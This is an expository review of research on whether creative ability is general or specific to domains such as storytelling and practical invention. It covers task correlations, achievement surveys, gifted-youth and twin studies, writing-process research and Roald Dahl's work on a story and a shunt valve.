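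In their 1996 reply to Baer, Regina Conti, Heather Coon and Teresa Amabile combined three earlier studies with overlapping participants, 90 young adults from an introductory psychology course. Together, the studies included four story-writing tasks and three art activities. If Baer's low correlations had come mainly from relying on single products, averaging several products should have revealed a relationship between writing and art.

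None of the 13 correlations between a writing task and an art task was statistically significant, and neither was the correlation between people's average writing and art scores. Baer reasonably gives this result a lot of weight, because it came from researchers who had predicted the opposite. The correlations within each domain were strong, which also counts against the idea that everything correlates at 0.2 regardless of content.

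Still, the lack of significance doesn't show that the correlations are zero. With 90 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.21 to be statistically significant, and the threshold is higher for any pair of tasks that only some of the 90 completed. True correlations of 0.1 or 0.15 could easily have produced these results.

### Evidence for a shared ability

Robert Sternberg and Todd Lubart found higher correlations with a more varied set of tasks. Their participants wrote short stories for odd titles such as "the octopus' sneakers", drew subjects such as the earth from an insect's point of view, devised advertisements for boring products such as cufflinks, and worked on unusual scientific problems such as how to tell whether someone had been on the moon within the past month.

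The study tested their investment theory, which holds that creative people "buy low and sell high" by taking up ideas that are unknown or out of favour, persuading others of their value and then moving on. According to the theory, this requires six resources: intellectual abilities, knowledge, styles of thinking, personality, motivation and a supportive environment. A person can use the same willingness to defy the crowd in a story or an advertisement but needs different knowledge for each, so performance should be partly general and partly specific to the kind of task.

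*Boundless Creativity* (Chen, Himsel and colleagues, 2006) reports a correlation of 0.37 between domains, about twice the figure for Baer's 128 pupils. Sternberg, in *The Nature of Creativity*, nevertheless describes performance as "moderately domain specific". The description is fair, since a correlation of 0.37 leaves 86% of the variation in one domain unrelated to the other, although part of that would be measurement error.

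The same research found one way judges can make abilities look more separate than they are. People who were more willing to take risks made more creative artwork but did not write more creative essays. Sternberg and Lubart looked into this and found that some judges had marked down essays that took unpopular positions. The essay writers may have been as bold as the artists but lost points for it.

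Chen and colleagues made the most determined attempt to show that creativity is general. They argued that earlier researchers had mistaken poor measurement for specificity, and compared creativity studies, with their one or two tasks, to achievement tests, which commonly have 40 or 50 questions. Their own participants were 158 students at a university in southern California, who produced work in three domains:

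- Verbal: two poems, two titles for photographs, and a story called "Beyond the Edge", for which they had 15 minutes.
- Artistic: eight small drawings, and a chair designed from triangles, ovals, rectangles and lines.
- Mathematical: seven exercises in dividing up shapes, which earned higher scores for less obvious divisions.

Different groups of trained student assistants judged the different kinds of work, so a judge's good opinion of someone's story couldn't affect the score for that person's chair. Half the participants were told to be creative, and the others were given instructions that didn't mention creativity.

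The eight types of task formed three groups that corresponded roughly to the three domains. Chen and colleagues found a general factor behind the three domain scores. It accounted for 45% of the variation under the standard instructions and 52% under the instructions to be creative, and they concluded that about half of the variation was shared between domains.

That conclusion makes the domains sound more closely related than they were. Even if three scores are unrelated, the largest component will contain a third of their total variation, because each score contributes a third. If the scores all correlate at r, the share is (1 + 2r) / 3. A share of 45% therefore corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.18, and 52% to about 0.28. These correlations lie between Baer's and those of Sternberg and Lubart, and are for averages of several products. Chance could also easily produce the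 difference between the two sets of instructions in groups of fewer than 80.

Chen and colleagues' other main argument has a similar problem. They treated all 21 pieces of work as items on one test and calculated Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistently the items on a test rank people. It was 0.73 under the standard instructions and 0.82 under the instructions to be creative, values that test designers usually find acceptable. But alpha rises with the number of items, and it can be high even when a test measures several unrelated things. If 21 items formed three sets of seven, with items correlating at 0.4 within a set and not at all between sets, alpha would be 0.74, even though the test measured three unrelated abilities.

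Baer raised a different objection, that students are not experts, so their ratings did not meet the requirements of the consensual assessment technique. Chen and colleagues had anticipated this and cited earlier research in which students' judgments agreed closely with experts'. Julmi and Scherm point out that studies of this question have conflicting results, so the objection is a reason for some caution about Chen and colleagues' study but not for dismissing it.

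The remaining correlation between domains is positive and small to moderate, and Chen and colleagues have some evidence about its source. Students with higher overall creativity scores tended to score higher on the SAT, the American university entrance test (correlations between 0.27 and 0.38), and to enjoy effortful thinking more (0.32 and 0.36). This fits a mixed theory quite well, because intelligence and motivation are the initial requirements in the amusement park model. SAT scores probably aren't the whole explanation, though. Under the standard instructions, verbal SAT scores correlated at 0.23 with artistic work and 0.29 with verbal work. If that were the only link between the two kinds of work, they would correlate at only about 0.07.

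Estimating the general, specific and random parts of each score together is more informative than inferring specificity from whatever a general factor fails to explain. Barbot, Besançon and Lubart (2016), in *The generality-specificity of creativity*, estimated these parts together for 482 children and adolescents who took eight creativity subtests. They divided the variation in scores into five parts: a general thinking process, more specific thinking processes, the domain, the particular task, and measurement error. The sizes of the parts differed greatly from task to task, but the general part was limited overall. Because the analysis estimated error separately, unreliable measurement is a less convincing explanation for the weak general part than for Baer's low correlations.

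### Puzzles in words and puzzles in pictures

The highest correlation comes from a different kind of study. In *Gender Differences in the Distribution of Creativity Scores*, He and Wong (2021) gave 206 undergraduates in Hong Kong ten insight problems, puzzles that people typically solve by suddenly seeing them in a new way. Five were verbal. In one, a magician claims to be able to throw a ping-pong ball so that it travels a short distance, stops dead and comes back, without hitting or being tied to anything. The solution is to throw it straight up. The other five were figural, or based on pictures. In one, students saw nine pigs in a square pen and had to add two more square enclosures so that each pig had a pen to itself.

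Scores on the verbal and figural puzzles correlated at 0.65. The two sets had reliabilities of 0.71 and 0.70, so the correlation corrected for random error is 0.65 / √(0.71 × 0.70), or about 0.92. Apart from that error, the students who were good at one set were nearly the same ones who were good at the other.

The students also took a test of divergent thinking with verbal and figural parts. In one verbal item they listed uses for a newspaper, and in the figural items they said what a pattern or line might represent. The numbers of ideas they produced in the two parts correlated at only 0.27, or about 0.33 after correction. Torrance himself reported an even lower correlation, 0.06, between the verbal and figural forms of the Torrance Tests, according to Baer's *The Devil Is in the Details*. How closely verbal and figural performance are related evidently depends on the task.

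The 0.65 is not evidence that storytellers are good at practical problems. People read the magician puzzle, but they solve it by thinking about how a ball moves, which requires no plot, characters or style. The problems in both sets also have correct answers, unlike a story, and general intelligence could help with both. The result does suggest that practical ingenuity, or at least the part that involves seeing a problem afresh, may not depend much on whether the problem is described in words or shown in a diagram.

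The students' divergent thinking scores were almost unrelated to their puzzle scores, with correlations between 0.08 and 0.18. Functional fixedness makes some insight problems hard, as it does the jammed drawer. In the classic example, people trying to fix a candle to a wall fail to notice that the box holding the tacks could serve as a shelf. If thinking of many uses for a newspaper doesn't predict success with these puzzles, it may not predict success with the drawer. This matters for research that uses lists of ideas as a stand-in for practical ingenuity.

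### Stories and practical problems

Very few researchers have had the same people both write stories and solve practical or design problems. Most studies that give the same people several creative tasks use poems, stories, collages, drawings or mathematical puzzles.

The chair-design task used by Chen and colleagues comes closest to a test of practical ingenuity. Under the standard instructions, chair scores were partly related to scores on the verbal tasks, with a loading of 0.47 on the factor to which the story contributed most. When students were told to be creative, that loading fell to 0.13, and the chair scores grouped with those for drawing and mathematics instead. Taken at face value, the first result suggests a link between storytelling and design and the second suggests hardly any, but each comes from a single chair per person in a small group. The task also didn't test whether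 a design would work, or even whether the chair would stand up. The students had eight minutes to draw their chairs from a fixed set of shapes, and the judges sorted the drawings into piles from least to most creative.

The moon question in Sternberg and Lubart's study is closer to practical ingenuity in one way, because a good answer has to be a method that could work. But it is still an exercise on paper, and the 0.37 figure combines it with the art and advertising tasks.

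Creativity research has also used more realistic tasks. Amabile's list of problem-solving tasks includes computer programming, surviving on a desert island and building a structure from ordinary household materials, which is similar to the drawer problem. A 1998 study by Ruscio, Whitney and Amabile covered problem solving, writing and art. Julmi and Scherm take its results as a sign that these are three separate domains, while Chen and colleagues describe the correlations as modest. Modest correlations are compatible with separate domains, and Amabile's theory also predicts them.

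A study designed to answer this question would have each participant write several stories and solve several physical problems that need no special training. Different judges would rate the stories and the solutions, and researchers would check that the solutions work. If the true correlation is 0.3 and each story or solution has a reliability of 0.58, a study with four of each per person would need only about 120 participants for an 80% chance of detecting the correlation. With one of each, it would need about 260.

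## Who goes on to write and who goes on to invent

People's later achievements are another source of evidence. Publishing a novel or winning a patent is stronger evidence of ability than drawing a chair in eight minutes. But it also takes interest, time and opportunity, so writers and inventors may differ in those rather than in ability.

### Questionnaires about accomplishments

Researchers often measure achievement with the Creative Achievement Questionnaire, which Shelley Carson, Jordan Peterson and Daniel Higgins published in 2005. People tick statements about what they have done in ten domains, and rarer accomplishments earn more points. In music, for example, playing an instrument well earns one point and having compositions reviewed in a national publication earns seven. James Kaufman reports in *Counting the Muses* (2012) that nine of the ten domains fall into two groups, and architecture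 fits neither. Writing is in an arts group with drama, humour, music, visual art and dance, while invention is in a science group with scientific discovery and cooking.

So people with achievements in writing tend to also have achievements in drama or music more than in invention. But cooking gives a reason not to assume that the groups correspond to abilities. In *Opening up Openness to Experience*, Scott Barry Kaufman (2013) gave the questionnaire to 146 pupils aged 16 to 18 at a selective college in Cambridge, England. Those who did better on cognitive tests reported more achievement in scientific discovery but less in cooking, and Kaufman left cooking out of the science score.

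James Kaufman's questionnaire, the Kaufman Domains of Creativity Scale, covers more ordinary activities. To develop it, he asked 2,318 Californian students how creative they were at 94 activities compared with people of similar age and experience. The answers formed five groups: everyday, scholarly, performance, mechanical or scientific, and artistic. The table shows how strongly some of the activities were related to each group (their "loadings"). A dash marks a loading too small for Kaufman to list.

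| Activity | Everyday | Scholarly | Performance | Mechanical/scientific | Artistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making up an original story | – | 0.42 | 0.38 | – | 0.30 |
| Writing fan fiction | – | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| Fixing something with duct tape | 0.34 | – | – | – | – |
| Carving wood | – | – | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Building with metal or stone | – | – | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.42 |

Making up a story and mending something with duct tape have no group in common. Practical ingenuity also splits in two, because building a robot and taking machines apart belong to the mechanical group but mending with duct tape does not. Someone who studies inventors may therefore learn little about people who are good at improvised repairs.

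Fan fiction is the exception, since it is related to the mechanical group about as strongly as to the scholarly one. The item gives *Star Trek* as its example, and people who like machines may well like *Star Trek*, though writing about a starship takes no mechanical skill. Activities in these data can evidently be related through shared interests, without any shared ability. Kaufman's statistical method also keeps the five groups uncorrelated, so the results can't show whether people who rate themselves highly in one group tend to do so in another.

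Paul Silvia and colleagues (2009) used latent class analysis, which sorts people into types by their patterns of answers. Achievement looked specific to particular domains on the Creative Achievement Questionnaire, where most people belonged to a large class with few accomplishments and small classes had achieved something in the visual or the performing arts. When people instead rated their own creativity in various domains, it looked general, because the classes differed mainly in how highly people rated themselves overall.

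Other attempts to sort people have found mixed types. Kerr and McKay (2013) profiled creative adolescents for a career programme. They found an engineering and technical profile and profiles for fine and performing arts, but they also report strong evidence of profiles that crossed between arts and science. According to James Kaufman, Zorana Ivcevic and John Mayer found five types of people, including artists, scholars and "Renaissance individuals".

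### How answers can make creativity look general

Baer attributed the general pattern in self-reports to each person applying the same generous or strict standard to every question. Mark Runco's research with schoolchildren suggests how much the type of score matters. He scored the children's reports of their own creative work for quantity and for quality. The median correlation between fields was 0.46 for quantity but only 0.16 for quality.

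The gap could come from differences in how freely children claim to have done things. If these differences account for 30% of the variation in each score, and the scores otherwise have nothing in common, the scores will correlate at 0.30, which is the difference between Runco's two figures. But some children really do make more of everything, perhaps because they have more free time or more encouragement at home. Quality is also harder to measure than quantity, which would lower the correlation for quality.

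Rare achievements cause the opposite problem. Suppose that storytelling and practical ingenuity correlate at 0.30, and that only the top 5% in each have a publication or an invention to report. If researchers record only whether each person has published or invented something, the two achievements will correlate at about 0.10. Most people have done neither, so they all score zero even though their abilities differ. The correlation between achievements can therefore be low even when the correlation between abilities is noticeably higher.

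### Openness and Intellect

Of the five broad traits psychologists commonly use to describe personality, openness to experience is the most closely linked to creativity. Some researchers divide it into Openness in a narrower sense, a liking for art, fantasy, feelings and sensations, and Intellect, a liking for abstract ideas and reasoning. In 2016 Scott Barry Kaufman and colleagues compared the two in four samples totalling 1,035 people. Openness predicted creative achievement in the arts, and Intellect predicted it in the sciences. Differences in cognitive ability and divergent thinking seemed to explain at least part of the link between Intellect and creative achievement in the sciences.

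Scott Barry Kaufman had earlier analysed the Cambridge pupils, who came from one of those samples, and reported effects for individual domains. He divided the traits further, into four factors. Intellectual engagement is enjoyment of ideas, and cognitive ability covers reasoning, working memory and mentally rotating shapes. Affective engagement is relying on feelings and empathy to make decisions, and aesthetic engagement is absorption in art and imagination. The table, calculated from his regression coefficients, shows the change in expected achievement for a pupil one unit (about one standard deviation) higher on a factor. A dash means the effect was not statistically significant.

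| Factor | All arts | Creative writing | Science and invention | Invention alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intellectual engagement | – | – | +72% | +54% |
| Cognitive ability | – | – | +53% | – |
| Affective engagement | +46% | – | −21% | – |
| Aesthetic engagement | +39% | – | – | – |

The broad columns fit the later result from the four samples, but none of the factors predicted creative writing. The effects for the arts came from fields such as music, dance and theatre. The small sample is probably not the only reason that aesthetic engagement didn't predict writing. The data are compatible with an effect on writing of up to about 21%, whereas the estimated effect on music was 59%. Openness may therefore predict achievement in the arts overall but be of little help in predicting who writes stories.

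The participants were also teenagers, and few had had time to publish or invent much. English pupils usually narrow their studies to three or four subjects at 16, and Kaufman notes that his participants were already specialising. A pupil who has dropped physics has less chance to do creative work in it, whatever their ability.

Even for the arts and sciences as a whole, the division is less clear than the main result suggests. *Insomnia and intellect mask the positive link between schizotypal traits and creativity* reports a survey of about 140 people in which those who rated their reasoning ability more highly had achieved more in art as well as in science and invention. Openness also has some connection with success in science. *Scientific Creativity* describes research in which more open scientists were cited more often, though they did not publish more papers.

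Openness seems to affect creative achievement largely through what people choose to do. In the study by Jauk and colleagues, openness had an indirect effect of about 0.32 on achievement through everyday creative activities (0.48 × 0.67), and a direct effect of only 0.05, which was not statistically significant. This fits the idea that open people achieve more because they spend more time on creative work, but the study measured everything at about the same time, so it can't establish which came first.

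People with one of these traits are somewhat more likely to have the other. Among the Cambridge pupils, the broad Openness and Intellect factors correlated at 0.16. At that correlation, about 1.6% of people would be in the top tenth on both, compared with 1% if the two were unrelated. Aesthetic and intellectual engagement correlated more strongly, at 0.38, so pupils who were absorbed in art were more likely than others to enjoy ideas.

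### Gifted children at fifty

The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, an American project that began in the early 1970s, follows gifted children for decades, so it can show whether writers and inventors differed before they chose their careers. Questionnaires filled in at one time can't show this. The study's researchers give the SAT to children of 12 or 13, several years before they would normally take it. Lubinski and Benbow (2021) explain in *Intellectual Precocity* that the early test is essential because by 17 or 18 nearly all these children would score close to the maximum on both the mathematical and the verbal parts, and their scores wouldn't show which ability was stronger.

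In the late 1970s, 563 of them, in the top 0.5% of ability, also took tests of spatial ability, which is skill at picturing shapes and how they move or fit together. Harrison Kell and colleagues looked up their publications and patents more than 30 years later for *Creativity and Technical Innovation* (2013). By then 160 had at least one. The researchers put each of these people into one of four groups:

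- 27 had published in the arts, humanities, law or social sciences.
- 35 had published in biology or medicine.
- 65 had published in science, technology, engineering or mathematics.
- 33 had patents but no such publications.

Kell and colleagues then used discriminant analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of test scores that best separate groups. Mathematical and verbal scores accounted for 10.8% of the variation between the groups, and spatial ability added 7.6%. The humanities group had higher verbal than spatial ability, and the patent holders had the opposite pattern. Those who published in science and engineering tended to score high on all three.

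It is impressive that a few hours of tests at age 13 predict anything about patents at age 48. Spatial ability is plausibly part of practical ingenuity, since someone working on the drawer has to imagine how the parts would move. Still, the three scores left more than 80% of the variation between the groups unexplained.

The groups are also poor stand-ins for storytellers and practical problem solvers. Lubinski and Benbow call the humanities group "literary", but they count, for example, a peer-reviewed article on history or psychology as literary. A person who writes excellent articles about novels may be unable to write a novel. The sorting also hid some of the overlap between kinds of achievement. According to Lubinski and Benbow, 32 people had both patents and publications, and the researchers counted them only among the publishers. These 32 people made up about half of all the patent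 holders.

### Ability tilt

Park (2007), in *Contrasting intellectual patterns predict creativity in the arts and sciences*, comes closer to storytelling because the outcomes include publishing a novel. Park followed 2,409 people from the top 1% for more than 25 years and used their SAT scores at 13 to calculate ability level (mathematical plus verbal) and ability tilt (mathematical minus verbal). Level predicted creative accomplishment in general, and tilt helped predict its domain, such as whether someone published a novel or secured a patent. *Non-g Factors Predict Educational and Occupational Criteria* summarizes related results from the same project. People with a mathematical tilt were more likely to hold patents or work as engineers, and people with a verbal tilt were more likely to publish books or work as journalists.

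Ability level appears to influence both writing and invention. Lubinski and Benbow divided more than 2,300 people in the top 1% of ability into quarters by level. Even within this group, patents and literary publications were each more common in the highest quarter than in the lowest. This bears on whether intelligence is only a minimum requirement, which the amusement park model left open. If more intelligence keeps helping in both domains, achievements in writing and invention should be positively correlated, at least weakly. Intelligence may help less outside scholarly writing, however, since cognitive ability was not significantly related to the Cambridge pupils' achievements in the arts.

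Tilt is easy to misread as a trade-off. Suppose that mathematical ability helps people to invent and that verbal ability makes no difference either way. The mathematical score equals half of level plus tilt:

maths = ((maths + verbal) + (maths − verbal)) / 2

If the chance of a patent depends on mathematical ability and not on verbal ability, both level and tilt will still predict patents. A child who scores 700 in mathematics and 500 in verbal has a tilt of 200 (the difference between the two scores), and one who scores 700 in both has a tilt of zero, but they have the same chance of a patent. To show that verbal ability hinders inventing, researchers would have to compare people with equal mathematical scores and find fewer patents among those with higher verbal scores. Even then, the people with higher verbal scores might have preferred other careers.

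Children whose scores tilted toward mathematical or verbal reasoning were seldom weak at either. Lubinski and Benbow describe two groups, 579 people in all, who scored in the top 1 in 10,000 in one or the other. Some who qualified through mathematics had verbal scores that were modest for these groups but still around the threshold for the top 1% of their age. Selecting children for an extreme score in either ability also exaggerates the contrast between the two, because a child with an extreme mathematical score qualifies without an extreme verbal one.

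These groups are too small to reveal much about people who do both. In one, 320 people, 15% had a patent and 3% had written a book. In the other, 259 people, the figures were 9% and 2%. If writing books and securing patents were independent, we should expect about two people in the two groups combined to have done both:

320 × 0.15 × 0.03 + 259 × 0.09 × 0.02 ≈ 1.9

Finding none at all would not be surprising, and so would not be evidence that the two are incompatible.

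### Interest and opportunity

In *Psychological Constellations Assessed at Age 13 Predict Distinct Forms of Eminence* (2019), Brian Bernstein, David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow followed 677 gifted children to age 50. By then 12% had become eminent, for example as professors at leading research universities, executives of large companies or award-winning writers. Their psychological profiles at age 13 distinguished those who became eminent in science and technology from those who became eminent in the humanities and social sciences, and both groups from the rest.

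The profiles combined ability tilt with the children's answers to a questionnaire about their values. *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise* describes the mathematical and scientific profile as a mathematical tilt with stronger theoretical and economic interests. Earlier research on such children had found that abilities and values together predicted their university degrees better than either did alone. The result for eminence is therefore evidence that children's strengths and interests together predict their careers, and it should not be credited to ability alone.

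Other results from the project also point to interest. Lubinski and Benbow compared 714 graduate students at leading American science and engineering departments with 756 people of similar mathematical talent whom the project had selected as children. The women in the second group were just as able, but their mathematical and verbal scores were more even than those of the graduate students or the men, and their interests were wider and less focused on science and engineering. The graduate students who had become leaders in their fields by 50 had been more interested in science and less interested in other subjects than their peers, and had put more time into their careers.

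Someone with two strong abilities has more careers to choose from. If scientifically gifted people who write well often choose work outside science, few people will produce both patents and novels. The same would happen if few people had both abilities. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to ask scientists to write stories and writers to solve practical problems.

Opportunity is harder to study because gifted children don't receive it at random. Lubinski and Benbow cite two 25-year studies in which children who had taken more advanced courses early, or skipped more school years, later produced more creative work, such as scientific publications, than others of similar ability. The extra teaching may have helped, but the most motivated children may also have sought it out. Jobs also matter, since a university historian has good reason to publish and little reason to patent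 anything.

### Twins

Twin studies compare identical twins, who have the same genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half on average. If identical twins are more alike in their achievements, genes probably play a part. Researchers can also check whether one twin's achievement in the arts predicts the other's in science, to estimate whether the same genes contribute to both.

Bates (2026), in *Creative Achievement*, analysed data from 2,141 Australian twins with an average age of 28. The twins took short cognitive tests, and most completed the Creative Achievement Questionnaire, to which Bates had added achievements in business, politics, the professions and the military. Achievement in the arts correlated at 0.22 with achievement in science and invention. Intelligence was unrelated to achievement in the arts (−0.003) and weakly related to achievement in science (0.16).

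Bates concludes that a single creativity trait, separate from general intelligence, contributes to achievement in the arts, science and enterprise. This would be the c factor that Baer came to doubt. But a trait that accounted for the correlations between the three kinds of achievement would explain only about a tenth of the differences in artistic achievement. A single factor can also reproduce almost any three positive correlations. The model had to fit the resemblance between twins as well, which makes it a better test, but all the achievements came from one questionnaire. A tendency to describe oneself generously could produce a similar factor, as could ambition or energy, and twins may resemble each other in any of these.

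Bates gives the heritability of creative achievement as 0.56 in the paper's summary, but lists that figure in the results as a path coefficient. Squaring it gives the share of variation that genes account for, about 31%. Identical twins' highest achievements correlated at 0.37 and fraternal twins' at only 0.01. If the effects of genes simply add up, the fraternal correlation should be about half the identical one. The low fraternal figure may be due to chance, because only 141 fraternal pairs had complete scores.

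In an earlier twin study, Örjan de Manzano and Fredrik Ullén also measured openness. According to Bates, they found that intelligence had a stronger effect on scientific achievement (a path of 0.48) than on artistic achievement (0.28). Openness had a stronger effect on artistic achievement (0.62) than on scientific achievement (0.54), though the difference was smaller. Both traits thus contributed to both kinds of achievement in different proportions, as a mixed theory would predict. Each kind of achievement also had genetic influences that neither trait explained.

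None of this separates ability from inclination. Bates cites another twin study that estimated the heritability of having a creative profession at 70%. Genes could have this effect by making people good at creative work, or by making them want it enough to put up with an uncertain income. The twin studies also combine writing with music, dance and other arts in one score, so they don't show whether the genes that contribute to storytelling also contribute to invention.

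### Illness among writers

*Mental illness, suicide and creativity* (Simon Kyaga and colleagues, 2013) uses Sweden's national registers to link the occupations of more than a million patients to their medical records. People in creative occupations, defined as artistic and scientific ones, were no more likely than others to have psychiatric disorders in general, except for bipolar disorder. Authors, however, had higher rates of schizophrenia, bipolar disorder, depression, anxiety and substance abuse, and were about 50% more likely to die by suicide.

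Registers avoid the problem of people exaggerating their accomplishments, and the samples are very large. But a difference in illness is weak evidence of a difference in creative ability. People can write alone and at irregular hours, so writing may suit those whose illness makes an ordinary job difficult. A scientific career usually requires years of uninterrupted study. Insecure work could also damage writers' health.

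Working conditions probably don't fully explain the link between illness and creative work. In an earlier register study, Kyaga and colleagues found that healthy siblings of people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder were also more likely than others to have creative occupations. The siblings may share some trait that helps with such work or attracts them to it. But the study again counted both the arts and the sciences as creative occupations, and many inventors appear in the registers as engineers or business owners, so writers and inventors have yet to be compared.

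## How writers and inventors work, and people who did both

If writers and inventors work in much the same way, one ability could plausibly underlie both writing and inventing. Records of achievement show who wrote and who invented, but not how they worked. Their methods are harder to study than their publications because much of the evidence comes from people describing their own work afterwards.

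### Is composing a story problem solving?

In "The Philosophy of Composition" (1846), Edgar Allan Poe claimed to have written "The Raven" with "the precision and rigid consequence of a mathematical problem". In the poem, a bird answers a grieving man with the single word "Nevermore". By his account, Poe first chose a length of about 100 lines, short enough to read at one sitting, and a melancholy tone. He wanted a one-word refrain with a long "o" and an "r" in it, which led him to "Nevermore". A reasoning person wouldn't keep repeating one word, so he needed a creature that could speak without reasoning. He thought of a parrot before settling on a raven, which suited the tone better.

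Many critics have doubted this account. T. S. Eliot thought Poe was either playing a hoax or deceiving himself. Poe had reason to make his method look deliberate, since he wrote the essay the year after the poem made him famous and had long argued as a critic that writers should plan everything for a single effect. The essay shows that a reader can explain the poem's parts as solutions to problems, but it is much weaker evidence that Poe found them by reasoning.

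Psychologists later recorded writers while they worked, to rely less on memory. *Writing as Problem Solving* (Hayes and Flower, 1980) describes the procedure. Each participant sat in a quiet office with a pencil, paper and a tape recorder, and opened an envelope containing a topic and an intended audience, in one case abortion for a Catholic weekly. Participants then thought aloud while writing for about an hour.

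The writers set themselves goals, divided them into smaller ones, and could change them in response to what they wrote. One, asked to write about women's role for a hostile audience, decided that a defence would be the worst approach and planned to humour the readers instead. Hayes and Flower described writing as planning, turning ideas into sentences, and reviewing, in no fixed order. Editing could interrupt anything, even in the middle of a sentence, and a new idea could interrupt anything except editing. Some writers polished each sentence before considering the next, while others planned the whole essay first.

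Thomson (2026), in *the process of writing*, finds these observations still apt, but the model built on them has been revised. Hayes, in *Modeling and Remodeling Writing*, removed planning and reviewing as separate processes, along with the "monitor" that controlled which process ran next. The participants were writing assigned essays, whereas a storyteller usually has to invent the problem as well as solve it.

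*Written Performance Indicators from Experienced Creative Writers* (Wirtz, 2025) comes closer to storytelling. Ten experienced writers, seven of them writing fiction, worked on their own projects while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. They could work for as long as they liked, and averaged 55 minutes. They then watched the recordings and explained what they had been doing. Much of their work was rereading. One writer drafted an opening paragraph in about three minutes and spent nearly four and a half revising it. Another sometimes knew the ending but not how to reach it, and would then reread the whole piece to work out what events could lead there. This resembles the search that Newell and Simon described, in which a solver compares the present situation with the goal.

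Some of the writers learned from the recordings that they had habits they had never noticed, such as mouthing the words as they reread. So Poe could have been honest and still left out much of what he did. But Wirtz had no beginners to compare them with, so these habits may be common to everyone who writes, not just people who write well.

*Creativity and "the Paris Review" Interviews* (2025) traces five standard stages of creative work through 2,000 pages of interviews with well-known fiction writers and poets: a first insight, preparation, time away from the work, a further insight, and checking. Psychologists have described scientific discovery in similar stages. But these stages are general enough to fit almost any long project, so the resemblance is weak evidence that writers and scientists use the same skills.

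### A murder weapon and a blocked valve

Roald Dahl, the British author best known for his children's books, worked on both storytelling and practical problems. His short story "Lamb to the Slaughter" (1953) needed an ending that would surprise readers but follow from what came before. In December 1960 a taxi hit his baby son Theo's pram in New York, and Theo developed hydrocephalus, a build-up of fluid in the brain. Surgeons gave him a shunt, a tube with a valve that drains the fluid elsewhere in the body, but it kept blocking. Dahl and two other men then designed a better valve.

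In the story, Mary Maloney's husband, a policeman, tells her he is leaving her. She kills him with a blow to the head, and his colleagues search the house for the weapon. The table's steps for the story are reconstructed from the finished text, and the rejected endings are invented for illustration.

| | The story | The valve |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The police never find the weapon, for a reason that readers don't expect but accept | Fluid drains from the brain and the valve doesn't block |
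| Constraints | Mary didn't plan the killing, so the weapon must be at hand; it must be heavy; the police will search thoroughly | Fluid must flow easily and in one direction only; the valve must be sturdy, cheap and easy to sterilise |
| Candidates that fail | She drops a poker in a river (believable but dull); a policeman hides it because he loves her (surprising, but nothing leads up to it) | The existing valve, which has slits in silicone rubber that debris can block |
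| Candidate that works | She uses a frozen leg of lamb, roasts it and serves it to the police | Metal discs in small housings, which let fluid past only under pressure |
| Test | Reread the story to see whether each step has been prepared, then try it on readers | Build a prototype, try it in animals, then use it in patients |

The leg of lamb meets all the constraints at once. Mary has it in the freezer for supper, so she needs no plan, and it is frozen hard enough to kill. Roasting it gets rid of the evidence, and the policemen know her well enough to stay and eat. Readers have seen everything they need to predict the meal, but by then they are thinking of the lamb as a weapon rather than dinner. The police make the opposite mistake. They look for a heavy tool and never suspect the meat, a good example of functional fixedness. By most accounts, Dahl's friend Ian Fleming, the creator of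 James Bond, suggested the lamb to him.

Work on the valve also began by narrowing the goal. According to Times Higher Education's *Fathers of invention*, Theo's London neurosurgeon, Kenneth Till, traced the blockages to the slits in the existing valve, which caught debris left by bleeding in the brain. The designers could then look for an opening that debris would not clog. They used two metal discs, each in its own housing (Hektoen International, 2021). According to deBettencourt's *Theo's marvelous medicine*, they also designed an introducer that covered the vulnerable part of the shunt to protect it while a surgeon was putting it in. Another designer, the watchmaker Rudi Schulte, patented a valve with a thin membrane that opened as the pressure rose.

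### Where the work differs

The same headings fit both problems, but a valve has to pass physical tests, whereas a story has to please readers, who can disagree. *The New Yorker*, for example, turned down "Lamb to the Slaughter" before *Harper's Magazine* published it.

Writers can also test their work much sooner. They can reread a page in a minute and lose nothing if it is bad. Testing the valve took far longer. Gutierrez (2012), in *A Tale of the Unexpected*, reports that Stanley Wade, the engineer in the group, built a prototype in 1962, and that two New York surgeons, Joseph Ransohoff and Kenneth Shulman, tried it in animals before Till used it in patients. More changes followed, and in use the valve sometimes drained too much fluid. But writers can't properly test a surprise on themselves, because they already know the ending. One of Wirtz's writers read drafts aloud to a group of eight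 to twelve people, noted their suggestions and crossed out any that went against what the piece was meant to do.

A writer can also change the facts of the problem. If the plot needs a freezer, the writer can put one in the house. Poe's essay opens with a remark by Charles Dickens that William Godwin wrote the novel *Caleb Williams* backwards, first getting the hero into difficulties and then inventing the causes. An inventor can also work backwards from the desired result, but can't change the properties of the fluid in a child's brain to suit the valve.

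The two problems also call for different knowledge, and neither kind would help with the other problem. Designing the valve required knowing how fluid moves through small openings and how to machine tiny metal parts. To make the ending believable, Dahl had to know how Mary would behave after the murder. She practises a cheerful voice in front of the mirror before going out to chat with the grocer. The calm, domestic narration also helps by making it seem natural that she roasts the murder weapon next.

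If writers and inventors share a skill, it is most likely thinking of possible ideas and noticing which constraint each one breaks. Process studies describe what people do, so they can't show how much this skill matters. Perhaps nearly everyone has enough of it, and good storytellers differ from poor ones in their knowledge of stories. To find out, researchers would have to compare how good and poor performers work at both writing and inventing.

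### Ideas from outside the field

Inventors often describe borrowing a mechanism from somewhere else, and in these three cases the source was another physical device or procedure. Wade built engines for model aircraft, with miniature pumps that kept the fuel lines clear. According to Proto (2015), Dahl persuaded him to model the new shunt on those pumps. The Hydrocephalus Association's *The People Behind Shunts* traces Schulte's membrane valve to the tiny mechanisms that watchmakers had made for centuries. Boston Children's Hospital's *The birth of ShuntCheck* describes how the inventor of a test for whether a shunt is flowing chilled the fluid with an ice cube and looked for a drop in temperature further along. Doctors already used a similar method to measure how much blood the heart pumps.

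Scotney, Weissmeyer and colleagues (2019), in *The Ubiquity of Cross-Domain Thinking in the Early Phase of the Creative Process*, studied outside influences more systematically by asking people with some standing in a creative field to list their works and what had inspired them. The 78 usable replies contained 298 influences, and raters judged that 81% came from outside the person's own domain. Among 262 students, the figure was 74%. Students who wrote had the highest figure (89%), compared with 72% for those in science and 68% for those in design, though the design figure is based on only 22 influences.

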